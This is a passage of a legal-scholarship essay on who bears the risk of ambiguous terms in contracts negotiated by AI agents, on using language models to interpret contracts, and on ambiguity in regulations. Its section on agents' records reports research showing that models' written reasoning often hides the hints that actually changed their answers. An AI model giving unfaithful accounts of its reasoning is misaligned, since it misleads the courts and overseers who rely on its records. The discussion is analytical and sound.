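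Toomey calls it absurd for two reasons. First, words may mean nothing unless somebody is trying to communicate. If clouds happened to form a sentence, it would not be anyone's statement. Second, every justification for enforcing contracts, such as autonomy or reliance, ultimately refers to what people think and want. Toomey concludes that courts should treat words as evidence of real agreement. On this view, the court was right to ignore Zehmer's claim that he was joking, because people who regret a deal have a reason to make up such claims.

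Mik (2025), in *Artificial intention, unintended contracts*, complains that every couple of years legal scholars revive the theory that contracts made by programs are invalid because programs have no mental states. Toomey's claim is narrower because it allows people to agree in advance to be bound by whatever a model produces.

That concession makes the widget example a poor guide to real disputes. Hoffman, in *Agentic...Zombies?*, agrees with much of Toomey's theory but points out that real agents have users, who authorised the agent without knowing the particular deal. A supplier may already have shipped goods in reliance on that deal. Hoffman adds that 49 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which recognises these contracts. If firms could escape contracts by blaming their agents, they would also use agents more recklessly.

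Toomey's second reason also competes with one of the main accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law*, which treats contract law as a way to promote efficient investment and exchange. On that account, a supplier needs to know that an order is enforceable before it buys materials, whoever or whatever wrote the order. Toomey could reply that an exchange is efficient only if it gives people what they want, but that would be a reason to consider what the users of AI agents want.

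The disagreement affects who bears the risk of ambiguity. If words are only evidence of intention, and neither firm had any intention about "days", a court must turn to a default rule. Under Gervais and Nay's approach, it can still ask how a reasonable firm in the trade would read the term. The two approaches may differ less in practice, because both can take into account the firms' wider purposes, such as keeping a production line running.

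Hoffman takes a position between the two. He thinks the objective theory is right about some questions, but that courts sometimes look for what the parties understood, even by questioning the drafter. He cites *Bruce v. Blalock* (1962), in which a South Carolina court asked what the parties would have said about a disputed phrase when they made the contract. That question has an answer even if nobody thought about the phrase at the time. But the buyer would probably have said "calendar" and the supplier "working", so the answer would probably not settle their dispute.

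Hoffman also considers a reply to his view. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared judging to writing a chain novel, in which each writer adds a chapter that fits the earlier ones and makes the whole as good as possible. A judge who reads contracts this way constructs the best meaning from the deal's structure, purpose and background, and doesn't need to know what the drafter thought. Hoffman answers that two agents closing a single deal overnight may leave no earlier chapters for a judge to build on. He worries that cases like *Raffles* could become common.

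Hoffman's worry seems too pessimistic for common phrases. Evidence from other suppliers could show how an industry counts "30 days", although no trade custom could have shown the *Raffles* court which ship the contract meant. The agents also learned their phrases from human writing. The worry is more convincing for wording that agents invent, but even then the rest of the contract may help. Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested this possibility in *Generative Gap Filling* by hiding terms in real contracts and asking readers to predict them.

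### Contracts that issue their own instructions

A different response is to write contracts that leave less for a court to interpret. *Self-Driving Contracts* (Casey and Niblett, 2017) describes agreements in which the parties set only a broad goal. When performance is due, software turns that goal into a specific instruction, using information gathered after signing. The paper's early example is car insurance whose price changes automatically with data about how the customer drives.

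The goal of a self-driving version of the delivery contract might be to maximise the two firms' joint profit and divide it equally. The software would track the buyer's stock and the supplier's production, then set the supplier a specific delivery deadline, such as 14 March, so nobody would need to interpret "30 days".

Casey and Niblett apply the idea to *Raffles* and conclude that the choice of ship would hardly matter, because the software would direct the parties to the most valuable outcome. They see no problem with consent, since people already agree to terms they have not read and to standards such as "reasonable efforts" that a judge will apply later. In their view, even a "fair share" of profits is no longer vague if the parties agree that an algorithm will calculate it.

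The goal is also written in words, so it can be ambiguous too. For example, it may be unclear whether "joint profit" includes the customers the buyer may lose next year if its line stops. The software has to assume an answer, and the firms can disagree about it just as they disagreed about days. If one party supplies the software, it could choose answers that favour itself. Casey and Niblett accept that the provider is the central problem for the law, and they favour independent suppliers that keep the code from both parties.

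Hoffman adds that they had deterministic software in mind, which always gives the same output for the same input. An expert could rerun such a program in court to check the result. A language model might choose 14 March on one run and 28 March on the next. The parties could agree that the first instruction is final, which would settle the date but not show that it was the right one.

### What an agent's records can prove

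AI agents can leave far more records than human negotiators, and a lawyer would want to search them for evidence of what the contract means. Hoffman separates two kinds of record. A provenance record shows what the user told the agent, what the agent had authority to do, which tools it used and what it agreed to. A fidelity record would be a trustworthy account of why it did these things. Hoffman thinks the industry has nearly worked out how to keep provenance records but doubts that fidelity records exist for most current models.

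Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text may not describe what produced the answer, even though it looks like a fidelity record. In the delivery case, the supplier's log might contain the sentence "30 working days is standard here, so I will offer 30 days" even if that reasoning did not produce the offer.

Hoffman relies on a finding from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did only about a quarter of the time.

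A later paper, *Lie to Me* (2026), applied similar tests to several families of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hints 69.7% of the time by one method of judging and 82.6% by another. Both rates are much higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but the models and methods differ, so the difference doesn't establish a trend. The reasoning acknowledged hints based on social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking rules. This is a problem for records of negotiations, because negotiations consist largely of one side pressing the other.

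The reasoning and the final answer could also differ sharply. By a rough keyword count, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, acknowledged hints in 93% of its reasoning but in none of its answers. A firm that saves only its agent's final messages might therefore lose the reasoning, the more informative part. These tests date from March 2026 and are weak evidence about the closed models that many firms now use.

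Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested models with more complicated hints in 2025 and argued that written reasoning may be more reliable when a task is too hard to do without it. This is little help to courts interpreting a term like "30 days", which a model can write without any calculation. It can produce the phrase from learned patterns and add a plausible reason, or none.

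Asking the agent afterwards is worse. As Hoffman points out, its reply is new text, and asking again may produce a different reply. A human witness can also lie or misremember, but at least had an experience to remember.

AEI's *Will AI agents make the perfect contract* goes further and argues that data logs or a model's explanations are unlikely to meet legal standards of proof. That seems right for explanations but too broad for logs. A timestamped instruction from the supplier is a business record like any email, and a court can use it without knowing how the model works.

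Such an instruction has limited value as evidence. If the supplier privately told its agent to count working days, this shows what the supplier meant, but under section 201 that meaning does not bind a buyer that had no reason to know of it. The instructions are most useful when they match. If both firms told their agents to count calendar days, a court can apply that shared meaning without a default rule.

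### A clause that keeps the logs out

Hoffman has drafted a contract clause that would stop courts from using most of this material to interpret a contract:

- The written agreement replaces all earlier communications between the parties or their agents.
- Prompts, settings, logs and reasoning are not terms of the contract.
- Neither party may rely on any account of why an agent proposed or accepted a term, including one generated later.
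- The final order is conclusive evidence of the terms, and both parties give up the right to use or demand agents' records to interpret them.
- The records remain available for other purposes, such as proving fraud, checking that the order is genuine, or deciding whether an agent exceeded its authority.
- If a court refuses to exclude the records, it should still give them no weight in interpretation.

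The clause has several advantages. It settles which document is the contract, which Hoffman expects to be a common problem when a deal leaves behind published terms, negotiated changes, logs and platform settings. It would also save the cost of searching the logs and protect secrets such as the highest price a buyer would pay. Finally, it removes a temptation to manufacture evidence. Without the clause, a firm could tell its agent to write "we understand days to mean working days" in its private reasoning before every deal.

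But the clause excludes both an agent's reasoning and its instructions, and the reason for distrusting the reasoning does not apply to the instructions. The table shows the effect on the delivery case if the remaining evidence is evenly balanced.

| What the agents' records show | Result without the clause | Result with the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms told their agents to count calendar days | Supplier pays €20,000 | A default rule decides |
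| Both firms told their agents to count working days | Supplier pays nothing | A default rule decides |
| The supplier privately chose working days, and the buyer gave no instruction | A default rule probably decides | A default rule decides |
| The supplier's agent later explains that it meant working days | A default rule probably decides | A default rule decides |

The second row is the most troubling. If the supplier's agent proposed the phrase, the supplier would have to pay €20,000 under contra proferentem, even though both firms had told their agents to count working days. In the first row, the burden of proof would leave the buyer with nothing, although both firms had chosen calendar days.

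The clause could also affect which default rule applies. A court needs the drafting history to find out whose agent supplied "30 days", and part of that history may be in the logs. If the judge treats this search as part of interpreting the contract, the clause excludes those logs. It does not clearly exclude the messages the agents sent each other, which may be enough to identify the drafter. If they are not, the court cannot read the term against its drafter, and the buyer loses because it bears the burden of proof.

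The supplier could use the exception for authority to get around the clause by arguing that its agent had no authority to promise calendar days and producing the agent's instructions as proof. The judge would then have read the instructions and would have to ignore them when deciding what "30 days" means. Courts might not enforce the clause in full, and Hoffman's wording allows for that.

A narrower clause would exclude agents' reasoning and later explanations but admit the users' timestamped instructions. A firm could still write a self-serving instruction, but that alone would not bind a buyer that had no reason to know of it. The parties could black out secret prices. Firms that prefer Hoffman's broader version should at least define "day", since they are giving up evidence that might have settled its meaning.

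## Asking a language model what an unclear contract means

Some judges and scholars think a language model could supply evidence missing from disputes like the one over "within 30 days". If a model could identify which reading the parties would most probably have chosen, courts would need contra proferentem and the burden of proof less often.

Judicial discussion of this practice starts with *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), an American dispute about whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT, which answered yes. In a separate opinion, he suggested that such models could help judges find the ordinary meaning of words, because they are trained on so many examples of how people use language. In a later case, he asked three models about the phrase "physically restrained", ten times each.

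### Answers that change with the question

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) put Newsom's questions to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and got the opposite answer. They then repeated the exchange 1,000 times. When they began with Newsom's wording, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?", the model then answered yes to the trampoline question 12% of the time and no 8% of the time, and otherwise gave no definite answer. When they began with "whats landscaping mean?", it answered yes 7% of the time and no 42% of the time.

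Their next example is a Florida divorce. A prenuptial agreement measured the length of the marriage up to the date when either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the filing and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which date counted. In earlier work, Arbel and Hoffman found that an OpenAI model gave the word "second" a probability of about 95%. Grimmelmann and colleagues put the question to a later version of the same model, and "first" came out more likely by more than two to one. When they made the question multiple-choice, GPT-3.5 gave option A a probability of 91%, whichever date they listed as option A.

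These models are years old, and the GPT-4 models tested depended less on the order of the options. But when the spouses' names were swapped, the probability that GPT-4 Turbo would immediately choose the second date rose from 18% to 49%.

In a larger test, the law professor Jonathan Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal scenarios and found the models unreliable when the wording changed, according to *Not ready for the bench* (2025). *Not ready for the bench* used more scenarios and controlled the changes of wording more tightly, and it also concluded that models' legal interpretations are unstable and poorly matched to human judgments.

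Arbel and Hoffman reply that Choi reported how widely the models' answers spread, not how often the verdict changed. By their calculation, rephrasing changed GPT-4.1's verdict at most 3% of the time in two of the five scenarios, 2–9% in a third, and 28–52% in the other two. They point out that all five scenarios came from hard appeals.

This reply helps less than it seems to. A court would most need help in the scenarios where the verdict was close to 50/50, because a default rule would otherwise decide them.

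Part of the instability may come from how researchers score answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared simple automatic scoring with scoring by another language model. The ranking of four models varied much more from prompt to prompt under automatic scoring, with a correlation of 0.31 between rankings, than under scoring by a model, where the correlation was 0.92. Choi's two methods also give conflicting results. For one scenario, Arbel and Hoffman calculate that one method implies the verdict changed at least 28% of the time, while the other implies it changed at most 3.5%.

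A lawyer can also exploit the instability. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) found that users can easily steer a model towards the answer they favour, even with a method that looks rigorous and neutral. A supplier's lawyer could try fifty phrasings of the question about "30 days" and show the court only the one that produced the most favourable answer.

Grimmelmann and colleagues' deeper objection is that even if models became perfectly consistent, their answers could still be wrong, and researchers would have nothing to check them against: "no experiment can determine whether a generative method yields correct results".

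### Hiding a term the parties had agreed on

Arbel and Hoffman designed their experiment with hidden contract terms to answer that objection. The parties had written each hidden term themselves, so it served as the correct answer.

The study began with three contracts from American court files. In one, an agency had booked a rapper for a European tour. The hidden clause gave the agency its commission even if a show did not take place, unless the agency's gross negligence was the reason. Readers learned that the artist had slipped, been injured and cancelled, and had to say whether the agency could claim its commission. They chose among four answers, shown in random order: full commission, partial commission, and two that gave different reasons for no commission.

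Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The 465 lay readers were right 55% of the time, the 77 law students slightly more often, and the 48 lawyers and judges 59% of the time. Six leading models averaged 88%, ranging from 70% for GLM 5.1 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6. A follow-up question tested whether readers had also predicted a detail of the clause. About 26% of people and 54% of model runs got both questions right.

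The models did worst on a supply contract for plastic bottles. The buyer had forecast needing 110,000 extra bottles, then refused to take them. Many lawyers assumed the buyer owed money only for signed purchase orders, which is probably the usual arrangement, but the hidden clause also covered forecasts. The models did no better than lay readers on this question. The models answered it correctly in 84 runs, but got the follow-up question about the price wrong in every one of those. They nearly always chose the price listed at the start of the contract, although the hidden clause set a different one.

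Arbel and Hoffman then tested why the models had succeeded. In one test they rewrote the three contracts to favour the other side, and in another they gave the models only the title. They also hid one clause in each of 119 commercial contracts, nearly all from 2025 and 2026. The table shows how often the models chose the right answer from four options.

| Test | Models correct |
|---|---|
| Three contracts as the parties wrote them | 88% |
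| The same contracts, rewritten to favour the other side | 60% |
| The same contracts, with the text withheld | 68% |
| 119 recent contracts | 87% |
| Those of the 119 whose hidden term was the normal one | 94% |
| Those of the 119 whose hidden term departed from the norm | 60% |

The models were right 68% of the time without reading the contract. Much of their success therefore came from knowing what such contracts usually provide. Arbel and Hoffman put that share at about two-thirds and attribute the rest to the particular contract's wording. Withholding the text reduced accuracy almost to chance for the booking contract but made no clear difference for the other two.

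The models are unlikely to have memorised the answers for the larger set, because 112 of its 119 contracts became public after two of the models had finished training. Accuracy was 98% for promissory notes, which mostly follow a template, but 61% for indemnification terms, which firms tend to negotiate. All six models failed on the same five contracts, each of which reversed a common rule. One licence, for instance, let the licensee pass on its rights to anyone without asking the licensor.

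Arbel and Hoffman stress that 60% on unusual terms is still higher than the score of any group of people they tested, but it is practically the same as the lawyers' 59%. People also answered questions only on the three original contracts, so nobody knows how lawyers would have done on the unusual terms in the larger set.

Another of their tests is less encouraging. They took 145 contracts and asked the models a yes-or-no question about who should win a dispute. In the disputes that other models mostly got wrong without the contract, reading it raised accuracy from 26% to 49%, which is about what guessing would achieve.

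### What a hidden term can't show

The main limitation, as Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge, is that they created the gaps themselves by removing terms the parties had written. The rest of a contract can still contain clues to a removed term. Another section of the booking contract, for example, stated that a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission. If the parties had never thought about cancellation, the contract might not have included that clue.

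The experiment also comes closest to cases in which the parties agreed on something but didn't write it down, or would have agreed if they had thought about it, so it shows little about cases in which they disagreed or would have disagreed. In the delivery case, the two firms would probably have wanted different readings, and a model would have to predict which of them would have given way, which is harder than predicting a term both wanted. Arbel and Hoffman add that predictable cases tend to settle, so the disputes that reach a judge may be harder than the ones they tested.

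Their results concern gaps. An ambiguous phrase poses a slightly different problem, because the parties did write something and the court has to choose between its meanings. Researchers could easily adapt the method by collecting contracts that specify "30 calendar days" or "30 working days", deleting the adjective and asking a model to restore it. The test would still have a weakness, because firms that include the adjective may differ from those that leave it out.

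Arbel and Hoffman's last caveat matters most for AI agents. Their method works because people trade one term against another, so a reader can infer something about the rest of the bargain from a high price or a strict deadline. If two agents wrote the delivery contract, a model might predict the missing word very well because it has learned how models write. The prediction would then show what an agent would probably have written, which may not be what either firm wanted.

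### The model's answer as evidence

Under Arbel and Hoffman's proposal, each side would present model outputs as evidence, and the judge would weigh them, decide the case and give reasons. In their example, based on the bottle contract, the manufacturer's lawyer reports that a model assigns an 87% probability to the reading that makes the forecast binding and 11% to the opposite reading. The lawyer must disclose the model, its version, the prompt, the settings and any tools it could use, such as web search. The buyer's lawyer can then run a different prompt or model.

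The judge could ask both sides to show how much their results change with the wording, or appoint a neutral expert. Arbel and Hoffman want severe penalties for lawyers who fabricate outputs. They also think a judge who wants to run the contract through a model should tell the parties first, because otherwise the result would be an expert report that nobody could challenge.

Grimmelmann and colleagues object to judges consulting a chatbot on their own, but they accept its output as evidence when a litigant offers it and the other side can attack it. The two camps therefore disagree more about how much the evidence is worth than about courtroom procedure.

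Grimmelmann and colleagues explain that a percentage from a model, such as 87%, can be at least three things. It can be a number the model writes in its answer, the internal probability of the next word, or the share of repeated runs that gave the same answer. In one of their tests, GPT-4 wrote that a reading was 90% likely, but the internal probability that it would write "90%" was only 54%. Neither figure is the chance that the reading is correct. Arbel and Hoffman measured how often the models chose the right answer, which doesn't establish that answers with a stated probability of 87% are right 87% of the time.

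If courts took the percentages literally, the tie-breaking version of contra proferentem could also become almost useless. A party in a civil case usually has to show only that its reading is more likely than not, and a model will almost never put two readings at exactly 50%, so ties would almost never occur. Suppose the supplier's agent proposed "within 30 days" and a model puts the chance that this means working days at 52%. The supplier would avoid a €20,000 loss because of a difference that a slightly reworded prompt might reverse. Courts would need to treat the evidence as evenly balanced unless the model's answer is both clear and stable.

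### Naming the model in the contract

Arbel and Hoffman suggest a "choice of model" clause to prevent lawyers from shopping for a favourable model after a dispute begins. Contracts already specify which country's law applies and which courts hear disputes. This clause would name the model that interprets missing or ambiguous terms and the procedure for asking it. They compare it to clauses that adopt an industry's technical definitions or a particular dictionary, but are not sure every court would enforce it.

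Arbel and Hoffman think a clause that names a model without a version should cover later versions, as a reference to an industry standard usually does. But in the Florida divorce, the later version gave the opposite answer from the earlier one. Firms can avoid this problem by naming a specific version, but the provider may withdraw it. OpenAI has already withdrawn the version that gave "second" a probability of 95%.

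Naming several models only partly helps. When Arbel and Hoffman required a strict majority of their six models, they got no answer on eight of the 119 contracts. The models also tended to make the same mistakes, so a second model does not provide a fully independent check.

Grimmelmann and colleagues doubt that such clauses can work, because the model's answer depends on details of the question that the parties can't settle until they know what the dispute is about. If they can foresee the dispute, they can agree on the answer themselves.

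That is a good objection to relying on the clause in court, but the clause's main benefit comes before signing. If both firms know which model a judge will consult, their agents can ask it about every term in the draft. If the model puts calendar days at 70%, the supplier knows it will probably lose an argument for working days, and can ask for the word "working" or raise its price. If the firms still leave the phrase alone, they may have accepted the model's reading, or one of them may have chosen not to start an argument. Arbel and Hoffman think a court should treat these two cases differently.

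### When one side drafts with the model that will interpret the text

The benefit before signing depends on both sides being able to run the test. If only the supplier can, it can check in advance how the interpreter will read a misleading clause, which few drafters can do. It can try a hundred versions of the delivery clause and keep one that a buyer would take to mean calendar days but that the named model interprets as working days.

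A choice-of-model clause could also remove the deterrent that contra proferentem provides against such tricks. A court would treat the model's answer as evidence of meaning and apply the rule only if the ambiguity remained. The clause would then protect the drafter, whom the rule should work against.

A buyer with access to the same model can run the same test cheaply, which removes most of the supplier's advantage. Consumers and small firms often won't do this, and they seldom have a say in which model the form names. In their cases, a court should either give the output little weight when the drafter chose the model, or read the clause against the drafter anyway.

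Knowing what the drafter tested would also help. Arbel and Hoffman would let courts examine which models the parties used while drafting and what those models predicted. But Hoffman has also proposed a clause that keeps agents' logs out of interpretation. That clause would probably block this evidence, so firms should think carefully before adopting both clauses.

The model's provider can also influence how it interprets a contract. *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) argues that private interests shape language models and make them unreliable for interpreting language. A provider may care a great deal how a court reads phrases in its own terms of service, though it probably doesn't care how the court reads "30 days" in a stranger's contract. A software firm should not be able to name its own model as the interpreter of its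 own form contract.

Even an honest choice of model can favour one side. The models in Arbel and Hoffman's tests leaned towards normal terms, so they would tend to interpret an unusually generous promise as an ordinary one. A customer whose insurance policy seems to offer more than competitors' policies would then lose the benefit of an unclear phrase, while a court applying contra proferentem would rule for the customer. Arbel and Hoffman concede that their method may favour firms in consumer cases, but reply that consumers could challenge its results more cheaply than a survey of what customers expect.

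### One answer where the text supports several

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) object to what they call "ambiguity collapse", in which a term has several legitimate interpretations but a model returns only one, bypassing the debate through which people would normally settle the meaning. Better models would not fix this problem. The paper's definition of ambiguity includes vagueness.

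Gur-Arieh and colleagues use *Snell* as an example. They argue that asking a model for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" assumes that there is one correct answer and that the model can find it. Most critics dispute the second assumption, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues dispute the first. "Landscaping" might mean making land more attractive, maintaining natural features or modifying the environment. A judge would compare these meanings, choose one and explain the choice so that others could challenge it. ChatGPT simply stated as fact that a trampoline could be part of landscaping.

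They add that agreement among all the models might be worse, because it would hide that reasonable people differ. In Arbel and Hoffman's experiment, agreement was misleading on two of the 119 contracts, where all six models chose the same wrong answer.

The objection is weaker against the outputs that Arbel and Hoffman propose. A result of 87% for one reading and 11% for another still shows the less likely reading, so the losing side can argue for it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues themselves recommend that systems show several interpretations side by side and explain where they differ. The assumption that there is a single answer is also better supported in contract law than for contested public concepts such as "democracy". If both firms meant calendar days, that is the right answer, and a court should try to find it.

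The person who writes the prompt still often decides which readings the model compares. If the supplier's lawyer asks only about calendar and working days, the percentages may leave out a third possibility, such as 30 days from when the buyer supplied its specifications. A court may also mistake a percentage for evidence of what the parties agreed. If neither firm thought about "days", a result of 70% for calendar days means that contracts of this kind usually count that way, not that these parties probably agreed to do so. That may be a sensible reason to choose calendar days, but the court would then be applying a default rule rather than interpreting the parties' agreement.

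### Which ambiguities would still need a default rule

The method could resolve ambiguities in ordinary terms of ordinary deals, where the parties probably wanted what most firms want and the rest of the contract fits that reading. For example, it might settle whether "within 30 days" means calendar days if firms in the trade nearly always count that way.

The six models Arbel and Hoffman tested all gave the same answer on 89 of the 119 contracts, and that answer was right on 87 of them, or 98%. If a court relied on the models only when they agreed, it would decide about three-quarters of these contracts with very few mistakes and leave the rest to a default rule. The share it could decide this way would probably be smaller in real litigation, because the parties would already have settled many of the easy disputes.

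A court could then use disagreement between answers to decide when to stop interpreting. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a similar system for moderating online content, which checks each case against several paraphrases of the same policy and sends it to people if the results conflict. A court could require similar checks for contracts. If the answer changes when someone rephrases the question, reverses the order of the options or swaps the parties' names, the judge should treat the evidence as evenly balanced and apply the default rule.

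Default rules would also still be needed when the parties left a term open on purpose, when the firms wanted opposite things, and when the model hasn't learned the usage of a small trade or community. Arbel and Hoffman would not use their method for one-off deals in such trades or communities unless the parties had asked for it.

Relying on models would also shift some of the risk to parties that bargain for something unusual without spelling it out. When a model assigns high confidence to the wrong reading, those parties will usually lose, whichever side wrote the clause. This is a fairly good way to allocate the loss between two firms with capable agents, because a firm that wants an unusual term generally knows that it does and can state it explicitly. But a customer who relied on an unusually generous standard form had no chance to add anything, so contra proferentem should still take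 priority over the model's prediction of what such forms normally mean.

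## Who bears the risk of unclear laws and regulations

The people bound by a criminal statute or a safety regulation did not negotiate its text and cannot reject it, unlike the parties to a contract.

A buyer that drafts a contract has to persuade a court if it wants to collect a late fee. But a regulatory agency often writes the rule, inspects firms, decides what the rule means and imposes the fine, and a court sees the case only if the firm appeals.

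Attribution is much simpler for laws than for contracts, because a law becomes the state's text when a legislature or agency adopts it, no matter who or what wrote the first draft. But the risk also falls on a third group, because the people a safety rule was meant to protect also lose when the state loses a case about an unclear rule.

In a hypothetical case, a transport agency adopts an AI-drafted rule: "Carriers must report each month on the brakes of their trailers. The fine is $1,000 for each violation." A carrier with 40 trailers misses one monthly report. The agency counts one violation per trailer and demands $40,000, while the carrier counts one missed report and offers $1,000. No official had considered how to count violations before the agency adopted the rule.

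### Rules that put the risk on the state

Under the rule of lenity, a court reads an ambiguous criminal law in favour of the accused. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), a man had been convicted of taking a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma. The law made it a crime to take a stolen "motor vehicle" across state lines, and defined the term to include any "self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane arguably fits that definition, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because "vehicle" makes most people think of something that travels on land. Justice Holmes admitted that thieves are unlikely to read the statute first, but thought the law should still give fair warning in ordinary language.

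A second justification for lenity is that only the legislature should create crimes. A judge who resolves a doubt against the accused may punish conduct the legislature never banned. This justification holds even if nobody reads the statute.

Like contra proferentem, lenity comes in weaker and stronger versions. In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a man "carries" a gun if it is in his truck's locked glove compartment, and said that lenity requires a "grievous ambiguity". In a 2022 case, Justice Gorsuch argued that lenity should apply whenever the usual tools of interpretation leave a reasonable doubt, while Justice Kavanaugh defended the stricter test. Under Kavanaugh's test, the state bears the risk only when the words are very unclear, and the accused bears it otherwise.

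It is uncertain whether lenity covers civil fines. *Bittner v. United States* (2023) raised almost the same question as the trailer case. Alexandru Bittner had failed to file five annual reports on his foreign bank accounts, and the maximum penalty was $10,000 per violation. The government counted 272 violations, one per account per year, and sought $2.72 million. The Supreme Court counted reports instead, which reduced the penalty to $50,000. Five justices agreed on that result, but only two of them relied on lenity.

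An agency could decide who bears this risk when it imposes its own fines. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) records that a commenter asked the department to adopt a civil version of lenity, under which it would apply any unclear statute or regulation in the way most favourable to the firm. The department refused because it thought the change unnecessary, given that its lawyers must already avoid "overly broad or unduly expansive" interpretations. But that requirement only rules out far-fetched readings, and lenity matters when both readings are reasonable.

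The void-for-vagueness doctrine goes further and allows courts to strike down the law. In *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), the Supreme Court invalidated an ordinance that made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a pavement and be "annoying" to passers-by. Lenity would not have helped much, since "annoying" had no second, narrower meaning for a court to choose. The doctrine is meant partly to give people fair warning and partly to prevent the police from deciding for themselves whom to arrest. It would not help the carrier, because both ways of counting violations are precise.

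Fair notice is a more flexible protection. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's reading of its own rule on disposing of toxic chemicals called PCBs. The court still cancelled General Electric's $25,000 fine because the company could not have worked out that reading from the rule. The state therefore lost the fine for past conduct, but firms had to follow the agency's reading from then on.

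The Department of Transportation has written a similar principle into its procedures. Its lawyers should base each decision to prosecute on a reasonable interpretation that the public has had fair notice of. They may cite a guidance document to explain how the department understands a rule only if the department published the document beforehand. A firm that thinks officials broke these procedures can petition the department's General Counsel, who may decline to review the petition.

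Tax law divides the risk of ambiguity between the taxpayer and the state. In *Gould v. Gould* (1917), the US Supreme Court held that alimony was not taxable income and that courts should resolve doubts about a tax against the government. American courts have not applied this rule consistently since, and they usually read deductions and exemptions narrowly, against the taxpayer. India's Supreme Court held in 2018 that the taxpayer gets the benefit of ambiguity in a provision that imposes a tax, while the state gets it in a provision that grants an exemption. Under the Indian rule, if a statute taxes "vehicles" and exempts "farm vehicles", the owner of a machine pays no tax if it is unclear whether the machine is a vehicle, but does pay if it is clearly a vehicle and the doubt is whether it is a farm vehicle.

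### Rules that put the risk on the people governed

For most of the past eighty years, American courts generally favored an agency's interpretation of its own unclear regulation. In a wartime price-control case in 1945, the Supreme Court gave an agency's reading "controlling weight" unless it was plainly wrong or inconsistent with the regulation. The principle became known as Auer deference after *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), in which police sergeants in St. Louis claimed overtime pay. The sergeants lost because the Court accepted the Labor Department's reading of its own rule, although the department had set out that reading in a brief for the case.

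Under Auer, the carrier would probably owe $40,000, because counting trailers is not plainly wrong and the agency could have announced its method for the first time in court.

*Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) narrowed this. James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, had finally won disability benefits but wanted them backdated by more than twenty years. His claim turned on what the Department of Veterans Affairs meant by "relevant" records. The Supreme Court kept Auer by five votes to four, but told courts to defer only if:

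- the rule is still genuinely ambiguous after the court has used all the usual tools of interpretation;
- the agency's reading is reasonable;
- the reading is the agency's official position;
- it draws on the agency's expertise;
- it reflects fair and considered judgment, and is not a convenient argument for the lawsuit or an unfair surprise.

Kisor himself gained nothing. The lower court looked again, decided that "relevant" was not ambiguous, and ruled against him without deferring.

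In the trailer case, a reading that first appeared in the lawsuit would fail the last condition. The agency might also struggle with the fourth, because counting violations doesn't require knowledge of brakes. It would have a better chance if it had published guidance explaining that each unreported trailer is a separate safety risk.

Under *Chevron* (1984), courts similarly had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administered. Deference puts the risk on whoever disagrees with the agency, and that is not always a regulated firm. In *Chevron* itself, the agency had chosen a reading that was easier on industry, and an environmental group lost.

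*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron*, so courts must now decide for themselves the best reading of a statute. Ambiguity alone no longer entitles an agency to win, though a court can still find the agency's reasoning persuasive and Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion. Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, expects dictionaries and traditional rules of interpretation to become more important as a result, although it is an old question whether judges use these sincerely or to justify an outcome they already prefer.

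So *Loper Bright* took the risk off the agency's opponents without moving it to the state. Neither side loses automatically, and neither can be sure which reading a judge will think best. Because the decision left *Kisor* in place, the court decides what "each violation" means if the phrase appears in the statute, but may still defer to the agency if it appears only in the agency's regulation.

### Whether deference rewards vague drafting

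In 1996 the legal scholar John Manning argued that deference to an agency's reading of its own rules gives the agency a reason to write them vaguely. Congress gives up power when it passes a vague statute, because someone else decides what it means, but an agency that writes a vague rule keeps the power to interpret it. The agency can leave contested details out of the draft it puts out for public comment, then supply them later through an interpretation, without another round of comment. Manning wanted courts to read regulations independently and give the agency's view only as much weight as its reasoning deserved. Justice Scalia, who had written the 1997 opinion in *Auer v. Robbins* upholding this deference, later adopted Manning's argument and turned against the decision.

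The argument for reading unclear laws against the government is close to the case for contra proferentem, the rule that ambiguous contract terms are read against the drafter. It may be stronger for regulations, because an agency enforces its own text and doesn't have to compete for customers. It is weaker for criminal statutes, because the prosecutor loses the case over words the legislature wrote.

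Defenders of deference reply that agencies know more than courts about the subject and about the rule. Justice Kagan's opinion in *Kisor* gives the example of airport security rules that limit liquids and gels. Kagan thought the security agency should decide whether a jar of truffle pâté counts. She also saw no evidence that agencies write vaguely on purpose, and pointed out that they have good reasons to write clearly, because clear rules are easier to enforce and harder for the next administration to reinterpret.

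The legal scholar Daniel Walters tested Manning's prediction in 2019 by measuring the vagueness of federal rules over several decades, and found no increase after *Auer*. This is good evidence that the decision did not have a large effect. But courts had been deferring to agencies since 1945, so *Auer* may not have changed the incentive much.

### Why lawmakers leave terms open

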